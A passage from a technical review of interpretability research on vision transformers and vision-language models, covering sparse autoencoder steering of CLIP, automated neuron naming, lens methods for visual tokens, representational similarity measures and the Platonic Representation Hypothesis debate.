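The highest similarity between two directions in the ReLU dictionaries was 0.2111 for both the supervised ViT and SigLIP, on all three image collections. That is close to what 12,288 random directions in 768 dimensions would give, and training on such different activations should not produce the same value six times. At least some of the directions probably never moved from their random starting points. If most of them didn't, these SAEs resemble the frozen-decoder baseline, yet they scored higher on autointerpretability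 than TopK.

One of the metrics also has a built-in dislike of rare features. The monosemanticity score measures how similar the images that activate an entry are to one another. In the version that Chiaburu and colleagues use,

score = Σ aᵢaⱼsᵢⱼ / (n(n − 1))

where aᵢ is the entry's strength for image i, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, sᵢⱼ is the similarity of images i and j, and the sum covers all pairs of different images. Dividing by the number of pairs, instead of by the total of the weights aᵢaⱼ, means that an entry active on 1% of images can't score above about 0.0001, even if those images are identical. This may be why matching pursuit did worst on monosemanticity and best on autointerpretability. The study gives good reason not to rely on any one of these metrics, but it leaves open whether better-designed metrics for sparser SAEs would agree.

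### Steering CLIP with single features

The best defence of SAE features is that changing one can alter a model's output in a way that its description predicts. Stevens and colleagues do this without disturbing the rest of the activation. An SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly, so they calculate the reconstruction error e − ê, edit the strengths from z to z′, rebuild the activation and add the error back:

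e′ = (W_dec z′ + b) + (e − ê) = e + W_dec(z′ − z)

If they change only one strength, the activation moves only along that entry's direction.

In CLIP's activations for a photograph of a blue jay, Stevens and colleagues found a feature that seemed to stand for blue feathers. When they suppressed it, a classifier changed its answer to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In DINOv2, they suppressed a "sand" feature in every patch of a beach scene. A classifier that labels each patch then called the sandy areas "earth, ground" or "water" and left the rest of the scene almost unchanged. Simply damaging the activations would be unlikely to produce such sensible mistakes. But these are selected examples, and the researchers don't report how often an edit fails or what happens when they edit random directions instead.

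Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) measured steering on a larger scale in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. CLIP can rank words by how well they match an image. The researchers set one SAE entry to a high value in all patches and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed across 5,000 words. Their steerability score is the sum of the squared changes, so it is about 1 if all the probability moves to a single word and about 0.1 if the probability spreads evenly over ten.

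Of 12,000 entries from layer 11, 1,322 scored above 0.1, and about 100 moved nearly all the probability to one word, such as "dragon". An "apache" entry spread the probability over related words, including "aircraft" and "rescue". Most entries had no focused effect.

In a sample of a quarter of the SAE entries and a quarter of the neurons, the entries could also steer CLIP towards more of the 5,000 words, about 550 compared with about 50. But the SAE has 49,152 entries and the layer has only 768 neurons, so the samples yielded about one word per 22 entries and one per four neurons. Similar shares of entries and neurons were steerable, so the SAE's advantage comes from having many more directions to try. Only a test with an equal number of random directions could show whether the learned ones are better.

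The steerability score also doesn't measure whether the word matches the images that activate the entry. For example, an entry could respond to photographs of carrots but steer CLIP towards "organisation".

A third set of experiments avoids this problem by choosing features from images first and then predicting what their removal will do. Hair colour partly distorts CLIP's judgement of whether a celebrity is male or female. Joseph and colleagues found the features that were more active for blond people and set them to zero. At the best layers, accuracy for the worst-affected group rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, and overall accuracy also rose slightly. Removing neurons chosen in the same way never raised the group's accuracy above 78.9%. The effect is in the predicted direction, but the percentages are consistent with a group of 180 people, in which case only six more people were classified correctly.

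Removing 495 entries that respond to written words had a larger effect, raising accuracy on one collection of images with misleading labels from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by only 0.7 percentage points. This is the strongest of the CLIP results, because the researchers chose the entries using artificial labels on ImageNet photographs and the benefit carried over to other collections. However, it is evidence about the entries as a group and doesn't show that each of the 495 has a separate meaning.

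Steering is harder when the output is a whole image. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) steered UnCLIP, which generates images from CLIP vectors. Entries from an ordinary SAE tended to produce noisier images than entries from an SAE with a concept bottleneck, a layer built around chosen concepts.

Researchers can also build sparsity into the network from the start. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) cites earlier research in which most SAE features from CLIP's shared image-text space responded only to images or only to text, even though CLIP is trained to match the two. *Sparse CLIP* instead trains CLIP to produce sparse vectors. The resulting features respond to both images and text, and they can steer a VLM that uses the model as its encoder. The model stays competitive with ordinary CLIP. Because the sparse features are the model's output, later stages certainly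 receive them. But they belong to a new model, so studying them can't establish which features an ordinary CLIP uses.

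## Giving words to features and visual tokens

A sparse autoencoder learns unnamed directions, so labels such as "sand" or "accident" come from a separate naming step. Most claims that a layer represents objects depend on this step, because researchers name the layer's neurons or features, group the names and count how many refer to objects. Wrong names can make the layer seem more or less conceptual than it is.

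### How CLIP-Dissect names a neuron

CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng developed, names neurons automatically. It needs a network, a large set of images and a list of words, but the images don't need labels. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, describe it in three steps:

1. CLIP converts every image and every word into a vector. The dot product of the two vectors measures how well the word fits the image.
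2. The network processes every image, and the researcher records each neuron's activation.
3. For each neuron, the method scores every word by how well it fits the images that activate the neuron most strongly. The best word becomes the neuron's name.

The score for a word c is

score(c) = Σ log[1 + q(D)(p(c|D) − 1)] − λ log p(c)

The sum covers all images D. q(D) is the probability that D is one of the images that activate the neuron most strongly, p(c|D) is how well the word fits D according to CLIP, and p(c) is how well it fits the images in general. The constant λ sets the weight of the last term.

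For example, suppose that λ is 1 and that exactly two images count as the strongest. CLIP gives "leaf" probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 for these images, and gives "outdoors" 0.4 and 0.3. The products are 0.06 for "leaf" and 0.12 for "outdoors". But if p(c) is 0.01 for "leaf" and 0.2 for "outdoors", the scores are log 6 and log 0.6, so "leaf" scores higher. The last term prevents words that fit almost everything from becoming the name of every neuron.

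### From colours to objects

Dorszewski and colleagues applied the method to four ViTs with the same architecture: a supervised model, DINOv2, CLIP and MAE. They named 768 neurons in each of the 12 layers, using about 113,000 images and 20,000 common English words. They kept only the neurons that scored above their layer's average, about 310 to 330 per layer, and used two chatbots to help sort the names into categories.

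In the first layer, colour was the main category in all four models. The supervised ViT had 19 neurons named "green" there. Textures and materials were common in early and middle layers. Objects, animals and plants dominated the late layers, where colour names had almost disappeared. ResNet-50 showed the same general trend. The categories also varied with the training objective. Nearly half of MAE's named neurons in the middle layers were named after textures, and about a quarter of CLIP's in the late layers were named after activities, perhaps because captions often mention them.

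The number of different names roughly doubled from early to late layers, which Dorszewski and colleagues interpret as a more diverse set of features. The vocabulary could explain part of this increase, because it included only 45 colours but 449 objects and machines, so a layer of colour neurons had far fewer possible names.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) relied on people instead of CLIP to label features. The researchers trained SAEs on the layers of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2. They annotated 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in total, by looking at the images and patches that activated each feature most strongly.

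They found a similar shift, from colours and lines in early layers to objects and other meaningful content in later ones. They also found kinds of features that Dorszewski and colleagues had no category for. Some early features responded to a particular row or column of the image, and others to curves at a particular angle. One responded to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lined up with the patch grid. By layer 5, one feature responded to the foreheads of many animals. Features in the middle layers were often harder to interpret, such as one for the narrow space between two objects and another for the vanishing point of a scene.

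The studies' agreement is good evidence for the broad trend, because they named different units in different ways. However, both looked mainly at the strongest activations. The annotators also saw class labels alongside the images, which could have encouraged them to choose object names in late layers.

The trend describes what the units respond to most strongly, not what information a layer contains. Almost no late neurons had colour names, yet Allakhverdov and colleagues could rebuild images with swapped colours from an encoder's final patch vectors. Late layers may encode colour along directions that combine many neurons.

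### A feature for dogs or for mammals

Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 for every dog, 4 for every other mammal and 0 for everything else. A test set has 1,000 images of dogs, 4,000 of other mammals and 5,000 with no mammals. The 100 images with the highest activations all show dogs, so anyone who sees only those will name the feature "dog". But across the whole set, the activation correlates at 0.79 with whether an image shows a dog and at 0.84 with whether it shows a mammal. "Mammal" is therefore a slightly better description of when the feature is active, although it leaves out the stronger response to dogs.

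CLIP-Dissect would make the same mistake. For a picture of a cat, q(D) is 0, so the picture adds log 1 = 0 to every word's score, just as a picture of a chair does. The last term of the formula also favours "dog", because "mammal" fits more of the images.

Showing annotators images from the whole range of activations would expose the problem. The autointerpretability score partly does this by also testing a proposed name on random images. But the best name also depends on how later layers use the feature. If they respond only to activations above 5, cats have no effect on them and "dog" describes the feature's role well. If they respond to anything above 2, "mammal" is better.

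Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MICLIP* that a stronger activation does not necessarily mean a stronger presence of the concept, since even a negative activation can make a model more likely to predict something. Their method learns a linear map from a model's activations to CLIP's vectors, using both the input image and the model's predicted label. It then names a neuron or an SAE feature by passing its direction through the map and finding the closest words.

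The names are tested on the final classification layer, a rare case where the correct names are known because each neuron scores one class. This test favours a method that has learned from the model's predicted labels, and it doesn't show whether names are correct in the middle layers.

Removing a feature can also test its name, as it did for CLIP's features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found that a feature it had named "graffiti" contributed to the supervised ViT's "freight car" score, because freight cars in ImageNet photographs often have graffiti on them. Removing features of this kind for seven classes made the model better at distinguishing images of the real object from images with only the misleading cue (average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904), while its overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. This is much stronger evidence for the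 names than a set of matching pictures.

### Limits of the word list and the namer

CLIP-Dissect always returns a word, even when no word fits. Dorszewski and colleagues removed the weaker matches, but the remaining names still included "itinerary", "habit", "slashdot" and "aaa". They cite a user study of CLIP-Dissect in which 55% to 80% of descriptions were fitting and 20% to 30% of neurons had no simple label.

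A list of single words also can't describe many of the features that people found. One SAE feature in layer 3 of the supervised ViT responded to the left side of an object. CLIP-Dissect would have to label such a feature with the closest available word, which might be the name of an object that appears in many of the images that activate the feature most strongly.

CLIP adds its own errors. It describes a whole image with one vector, but an early feature may be active in a single patch, so the name could come from something else in the picture. CLIP also represents an object and its written name similarly, so it might give the same name to a neuron that responds to spiders and one that responds to the word "spider".

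### Where a feature is active and what activates it

DINOv2's "Elsewhere" concepts are active away from the object that activates them, so even a perfect description of the most active patch can be wrong about the feature. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) gives the example of a CLIP feature labelled "Despair". In one image, the feature was most active on a patch of floor, so someone captioning that patch would have called the feature "floor", but the evidence for it came from spilled pills elsewhere. The paper reports that the feature is active only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face.

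To find what causes a feature to activate, Han and colleagues traced its activation backwards through the SAE and the transformer and scored each image patch by its contribution. They tested these scores by starting with a blank image and adding patches of the original, highest score first. The feature's activation recovered more when they added patches in this order than when they started with the patches where the feature was most active. The advantage was modest for features that are active on the thing they represent.

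They also checked the first 100 features in each layer by hand, looking for features that were active in a different part of the image from the content that caused them. Such features were rare before layer 9, where all of them were active only on the CLS token. Their share peaked at about 14% in layer 22. They tended to represent more abstract or composite ideas, such as "three" or "knight in armour". The location of a feature's activity therefore seems to be a fair guide to its cause for most features, but a less reliable one in the layers where researchers most often look for concepts. The exact share is uncertain because the judgments were subjective and a mostly blank image is unlike anything the model normally processes.

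### Feature visualisation

Goh and colleagues used feature visualisation on CLIP, an older technique that adjusts an image's pixels to maximise a neuron's activation. In 2023, Geirhos and colleagues showed that researchers can't rely on the resulting pictures. They built networks in which feature visualisation produced arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the networks processed photographs. They also found that ordinary networks process the pictures made by feature visualisation very differently from natural images.

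*Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, also from 2023, tested whether people could use example images to predict which new image would activate a neuron more. In more than 130,000 responses about nine models, it found no sign that larger models or more training data made neurons easier to understand. None of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet, from 2014.

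Many later studies use real images and examine SAE features instead of neurons. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. Both groups found the features easier to interpret in every layer. This is encouraging, but the ratings measure how easily people can find a pattern in the strongest examples. A feature for mammals whose strongest examples are all dogs would also get a high rating, even if people mistook it for a dog feature.

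### Three lenses for visual tokens

In a VLM, visual tokens pass through the same layers as words, so researchers can try to name a visual token by finding the most similar word vector. If h is the token's activation at some layer, three common methods score the candidates as follows:

logit lens: h·u

EmbedLens: h·e / (|h||e|)

LatentLens: h·r / (|h||r|)

In the logit lens, u is the vector the model uses at its output to score a word as the next one. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduced EmbedLens, in which e is the vector that represents a word when it first enters the model. In LatentLens, r is the activation a word produces at some layer when it appears in a real phrase.

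Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, compared all three formulas. They made nine VLMs by connecting each of three image encoders to each of three language models and training only the connection, and also tested six existing VLMs. For LatentLens, they ran about three million short image descriptions through each language model and stored activations from eight layers. They gave GPT-5 the image and the five words that best matched a visual token. GPT-5 counted the token as interpretable if at least one of the words was related to the patch or the rest of the image. Its judgments matched those of human annotators in 84.4% of 1,020 cases.

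On average across all the models and layers, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with the EmbedLens formula and 24% with the logit lens. The table gives percentages for four of the VLMs that Krojer and colleagues made. It includes the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer.

| Language model and encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
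|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 and SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 |
| LLaMA3 and DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2 and SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 |
| OLMo and CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 |

The second model scores low on the logit lens because its visual tokens resemble the language model's middle-layer representations of words rather than its output representations. A researcher who used only that lens might conclude that over 90% of the tokens were meaningless. Suppose a language model represents "clock" as (1, 0, 0) at its input, (0, 1, 0) in its middle layers and (0, 0, 1) at its output. A visual token of (0, 1, 0) then matches "clock" perfectly in LatentLens but has no similarity to it in the other two lenses, which return some unrelated word.

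Krojer and colleagues found evidence of such a mismatch. Visual tokens at the input of the language model were most similar to text activations from middle layers, often layer 8 or 16. An experiment by Fan and colleagues fits this result. They retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B so that visual tokens skipped the early layers and entered at layer 5. The retrained model averaged 53.3 on a range of tasks, compared with 52.7 for the original.

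The logit lens also tends to return words that might come next. For an image containing the written word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", but the logit lens returned "potato". Even when the logit lens's top words are useless, its scores for other words can contain information. The VELens probes relied on this information to detect colours and materials.

Some visual information may have no good word. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) studied the vectors that attention retrieves from visual tokens. The study matched points on an object in one photograph to the corresponding points in another by finding the most similar vectors. This method can show that a model encodes a particular point on a car door without needing a word for that point. The best set of these vectors scored 46.1, compared with 36.9 for the visual tokens at the input.

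### When a token really is uninformative

Fan and colleagues conclude that about 40% of visual tokens carry no meaning specific to the image. They divide these into "sink" tokens, which are nearly identical for every image, and "dead" tokens, for which EmbedLens mostly returns punctuation and fragments of words. Unreadable output is weak evidence that a token carries no such meaning, but Fan and colleagues also removed the dead tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model's average score rose from 52.7 to 53.7, whereas removing the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1.

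Removing tokens gives much better evidence because it tests whether the model's output depends on them. It still doesn't prove that the dead tokens are empty, since other tokens may contain the same information. High similarity between tokens from different images doesn't prove this either. Suppose two such tokens share a part of length 10, and each also has its own part of length 1, with all three parts at right angles. Their cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99, although each contains something specific to its image.

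A large shared part can also distort a lens's results, because it largely determines which text vector is closest. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues reported that a few text vectors were the closest match for most visual tokens in three existing VLMs, whatever the image showed, which sharply reduced readability at some layers. After they rescaled each dimension of the visual and text vectors separately, using its average and spread, about 50% to 80% of the tokens were interpretable at every layer.

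The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Fan and colleagues classified about 60% of visual tokens as informative, and LatentLens found 55% to 62% interpretable in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. A useful next step would be to check whether the informative tokens are also the interpretable ones.

### What a fluent phrase adds

LatentLens can show the whole phrase that contains a matched word, such as "stone tower with gold clocks". The similarity score compares the visual token with the activation for only one word, here "clocks", although that activation also reflects the words before it. A reader may easily assume that the visual token also represents the stone and the gold.

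Krojer and colleagues found that GPT-5 was prone to this mistake. Given full sentences, it more often reported associations where there may have been none, so they gave it only the matching words. The 68% figure therefore doesn't depend on persuasive phrases. They also examined 50 matches themselves and judged that the preceding words helped in 64% of cases and misled in 8%. But they chose these from matches GPT-5 had already accepted.

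Other results suggest that the details of a phrase are unreliable. For one visual token, the closest phrase in the collection was "a white and black peaked building with a peaked roof", with a similarity of 0.415. A search for better phrases found "grand arched beige building", at 0.463. Both phrases suggest that the token encodes a building, but the small difference in similarity is little reason to believe that it encodes beige arches. Retraining the connection between CLIP and OLMo from a different random start changed half of the five closest words on average, although the new ones had similar meanings.

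Matching visual tokens to single words can also overstate how interpretable the tokens are. Krojer and colleagues trained one VLM only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of an image. GPT-5 still judged about 38% of the VLM's visual tokens interpretable, but the matches were the same few general words, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". A stricter control would be to show GPT-5 the matches from a different image and measure how often it still found a connection.

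Readability is also a poor measure of how well a model uses its visual tokens. VLMs with a DINOv2 encoder had about as many interpretable tokens as those with CLIP or SigLIP, but their captions scored 4.4 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for the others. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown whether the content they find affects the model's output. One test would be to shift a visual token's representation towards a different word and check whether the caption changes to match.

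A lens can also make a smooth representation look categorical. If a visual token changed evenly as a picture morphed from a cat into a dog, the closest word could still switch from "cat" to "dog" halfway, because picking one word from a list adds a boundary, as a classifier's threshold does.

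## Comparing representations between models and with people

Researchers can also compare whole layers without naming any of their features. They give two systems the same images, or captions of those images if one system is a language model, and measure how closely the systems agree on which images are similar. The comparison can be between two image encoders, an image encoder and a language model, or a network and a person.

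### Three measures of similarity

Activations from two networks can have different lengths, and their entries have no common order. The usual measures therefore compare how the images relate to one another within each system. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives formulas for three of these measures. In each, x₁ to x_n are the activations for n images in one system, and y₁ to y_n are those in the other.

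Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance d between every pair of images in each system, then checks whether the two systems rank the pairs in the same order:

RSA = rank correlation between d(xᵢ, xⱼ) and d(yᵢ, yⱼ), over all pairs of images

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) also depends on the sizes of the relations. Let X and Y be tables with one activation per row, after subtracting the average activation. Then

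CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. CKA is 1 if one set of activations is a rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of the other.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap finds the k nearest neighbours of each image in both systems, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and averages the share they have in common:

overlap = (1/n) Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

Palacios and colleagues' label overlap also uses neighbours, but compares them with class labels instead of with a second system.

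In a made-up example, each activation is a single number:

| | Eagle | Sparrow | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| System B | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Both systems put the two birds closest together and the eagle and lorry furthest apart, so RSA is 1. Every item also has the same nearest neighbour in both, so the overlap for k = 1 is 1. CKA is only 0.94 because the spacing differs.

A score means little without its chance level. Suppose two unrelated systems each pick 10 neighbours for an image from the other 1,023 images in a set of 1,024. Each of the first system's picks has a 10 in 1,023 chance of being among the second system's picks, so the expected overlap is about 1%. An overlap of 14% is about fourteen times the chance level, even though it looks low.

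### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, describe it as the claim that growing networks converge on a common representation of the world, whatever kind of data they learn from. As an argument about abstract content, it has five steps:

1. An image encoder such as DINOv2 learns only from images and a language model only from text, so neither can copy the other.
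2. A photograph and its caption have almost no surface features in common.
3. If the two models still place the same items close together, the agreement must reflect what the items show or describe.
4. Such agreement exists, and it grows as language models become more capable.
5. The best explanation is that both models are recovering the structure of the world that produced the photographs and the text, so better models will come closer to a single representation.

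The third step, which makes the link to abstraction, is reasonable, although captions sometimes mention appearance, as in "black-and-white photograph". The fifth is more doubtful. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that there is good evidence of shared structure but reject the conclusion that it reflects a fundamental level of reality. The structure could come from the algorithms that produce the vectors, the way human brains process information, or the environments people live in. People took the photographs and wrote the text, so on this view the shared content might be specific to humans, even if it is abstract.

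The evidence for the fourth step came from measuring neighbour overlap (k = 10) on 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. Most of the later dispute is about how to interpret that test.

### Recalibrating 204 pairs of models

Gröger and colleagues repeated the test with 204 pairs of image and language models. They found two ways a larger model can get a higher score without having more in common with the other model.

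Linear CKA depends partly on the number of entries in a layer's activation vectors. For two unrelated sets of n random vectors, each with d independent entries, it is about d/(n + d) instead of zero. With 1,024 images and 1,024 entries, that is 0.5. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so their chance level is lower, but it still tends to rise with the number of entries. Neighbour overlap largely avoids this problem because its chance level depends only on n and the number of neighbours, k.

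The number of layers can also inflate the score, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A 24-layer encoder and a 32-layer language model give 768 pairs that could match by chance, while two 12-layer models give 144.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and again took the highest score over all pairs of layers. They repeated this many times to find a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

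s_cal = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 therefore becomes 0.17.

Calibration sharply reduced global measures such as CKA, which depend on the distances or similarities among all the images, and removed most of their rise with capability. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no alignment after calibration. The models' representations therefore matched in which images are neighbours, but not in how close those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues instead propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge only on local neighbourhood relationships.

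### Larger collections of images

This test is only loosely local, because 10 neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%. In such a small collection, a sports car's nearest neighbour may be the only other car, in both models. In a larger collection, its nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose in the image model, but a caption about the same make in the language model.

Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 test items but searched for their nearest neighbours among up to 15 million others. For DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the overlap among 10 neighbours fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Pairs of models that work with the same kind of data kept an overlap of 35% to 62% in the larger collections, so the size of the collection doesn't explain the whole fall. When the number of neighbours was set to 1% of the collection, agreement between the image and language models stayed stable.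 An overlap of 0.8% is still about 12,000 times the chance level, but the matches Koepke and colleagues show at this scale are mostly near-duplicates.

This is strong evidence that the original test measured agreement about broad categories. Longer captions didn't close the gap. On ImageNet photographs, agreement stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words, and overall RSA was only 51% to 58% of the RSA between two image models.

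Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models share coarse structure but organise fine detail differently. One of their results fits this less well. When they compared only images of the same class, RSA between image and language models was 77% to 85% of RSA between two image models, a higher percentage than when they compared all images together. The percentage could be high because RSA between the two image models was low, so this result doesn't refute their conclusion, but it does suggest that image and language models agree on some detail within categories.

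### Global links and better captions

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (September 2026) question the contrast between local and global agreement. They point out that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in more than scale, because neighbour overlap records only which items are related, whereas CKA also depends on the strength of the relations.

One global measure that ignores distances compares two models' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and the score is the share of links that the two trees have in common. After calibration, the score was significant for all 204 pairs of models and generally rose with capability. Its correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968. Some of that correlation is inevitable, because the tree always includes the link between each item and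 its nearest neighbour. At least half of the tree's links are therefore local, which makes the score a weak test of global structure.

You and colleagues then gave each link or neighbour that two models share a weight according to how well its distances match:

w = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ)

Here D_X and D_Y are the two distances after rescaling, and τ now sets how strict the comparison is. If the distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and less than 0.0001 for τ = 0.01. At these settings, the local score fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value, and the global score fell by almost the same proportions. A stricter comparison has to lower the scores, so these drops don't show that the distances disagree badly. The scores also rose less steeply with capability as the comparison became stricter, which is better evidence of disagreement.

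Researchers also dispute whether agreement still grows with capability. Koepke and colleagues found that newer language models no longer followed the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues partly defended the hypothesis in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (November 2026), showing that the trend depends on the captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between neighbour overlap with DINOv3 and accuracy on a general knowledge test was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. When another model cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, the correlation was still 0.59, so the quality of a caption seems to matter more than its length. Mathematical ability did not correlate significantly with overlap.

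Herbst and colleagues also found that, with good captions, separately trained image and language models reached an overlap above 30%, compared with about 50% for two models of the same kind. They scored higher than CLIP, whose training compares images with texts but not with other images, and so doesn't directly require the two sets of neighbours to agree. Overlap is therefore a poor guide to how well a model can connect a picture with its description. All these tests used 1,024 items and 10 neighbours, so they support the trend for broad agreement but don't refute the result from larger collections.

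### Odd-one-out judgements

Comparisons with people often use the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three objects and chooses the one least like the other two. Hebart and colleagues used 4.70 million human choices to describe objects by 66 dimensions, such as how metallic or artificial they are. As E, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, each object gets a vector w, and the probability that i and j are the most similar pair in a set of three is

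p(i, j) = exp(wᵢ·wⱼ) / [exp(wᵢ·wⱼ) + exp(wᵢ·w_k) + exp(wⱼ·w_k)]

If the dot product is 3 for a cat and a dog and 1 for either animal and a lorry, the model predicts that 79% of people will choose the lorry as the odd one out.

Du and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to AI models. According to Ramidi and Scharp, Du's team analysed 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 objects, comparing people with ChatGPT-3.5 and the multimodal model Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. The models' choices also produced 66-dimensional descriptions. Many dimensions were easy to interpret, such as "animal-related" or "fine-grained pattern", and they aligned strongly with the human ones. This is good evidence that the models judge similarity using criteria like people's. But the dimensions summarise the models' answers, not their activations, so they don't show that any layer contains 66 such directions.

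E and colleagues used the human dimensions to train Qwen3-VL models. For each set of three objects, they found the dimension whose removal would most change the predicted choice and had a language model turn it into a written explanation. They then trained the models on the explanations and choices. After training, the models matched human choices more often, about 56% to 57% of the time, but they may have learned to write human-like reasons without using them to decide.

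### Aligning models at several levels

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, changed image encoders directly. They started with THINGS, a collection of human odd-one-out choices about 1,854 objects, and learned a linear transformation of SigLIP's activations that predicted those choices. This "teacher" matched people's choices 61.7% of the time, close to the 66.7% maximum set by disagreement between people. They then used it to label sets of three ImageNet photographs, each with two from one cluster and one from another, producing a dataset they call AligNet. Finally, they trained other encoders to reproduce the teacher's similarities.

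The Levels test set contains answers from 473 people. Its coarse questions involve three very different kinds of thing, fine questions involve three things from one category, and boundary questions test whether the model separates one category from another. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each encoder agreed with the majority of people. Guessing would score 33%.

| Level | Before training | After training | Agreement between people |
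|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
| Fine | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
| Category boundary | 70.4–93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

A model can score above the agreement between people because it only has to predict the majority, from which individuals often differ.

A supervised ViT-B had the lowest coarse score before training, 36.1%, although supervised encoders were close to the human level at category boundaries. Neural collapse would produce this combination because it leaves all classes equally far apart. Before training, the ViT-B placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After training, it placed lizards closer to other animals.

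The training also improved performance on other tasks. When classifiers had one labelled example per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of encoder and dataset. Accuracy also rose on tests where the training and test images came from different subgroups of a category. This second result is more relevant to abstraction because the test resembles training a probe under some conditions and testing it under others.

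However, more human-like representations don't always help. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which models with high or low alignment learned well from a few examples, while those with intermediate alignment did worse. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores context and cultural differences, and that human judgements contain errors a model needn't copy.

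### An easy feature and a hard one

All these scores give more weight to whatever makes activations vary most. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) show that a computation can be essential to a network and still contribute little variance.

They trained a small network on lists of 32 zeros and ones. It had to report two features:

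easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

Only inputs A, W, X, Y and Z are relevant. The hard feature is 1 when an odd number of its four inputs are 1. The network learned both features perfectly, including on new lists, and they were equally important to its output.

The researchers then examined the last layer before the output. For each feature, they predicted the activation h from the feature's value and calculated the share of variance explained:

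R² = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where ĥ is the prediction and h̄ the average activation. As Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Representation biases*, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%.

The network used the weak signal. Moving the activations along the direction for the hard feature reversed the network's answer about that feature for every input, without changing its answer about the easy one. This took a smaller push than reversing its answer about the easy feature. But on a plot of the two main directions of variation, the activations formed two groups that reflected only the easy feature.

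As a simplified example, suppose a layer contains only the two features, with variances of 10 and 1. Its linear CKA is 10/√101, or 0.995, with a network that computes only the easy feature, and 1/√101, or 0.10, with a network that computes only the hard one. The first pair looks almost identical by this score, although one network lacks the hard feature, which is half of the task.

The RSA experiments gave similar results. Networks that computed both features looked very similar to those that computed only the easy one. Networks trained on the same hard features sometimes looked less similar to one another than to networks trained on easier features. Using cosine distance instead of ordinary distance didn't solve the problem.

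Part of the bias arises because the network learns the easy feature first, and training on the hard one first narrows the gap. The rest seems to arise because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can determine whether exactly one of X and Y is 1 by computing "X or Y, but not both" or "X without Y, or Y without X". The intermediate results differ, so two networks can give the same answers with quite different activations. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance from all patterns of its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

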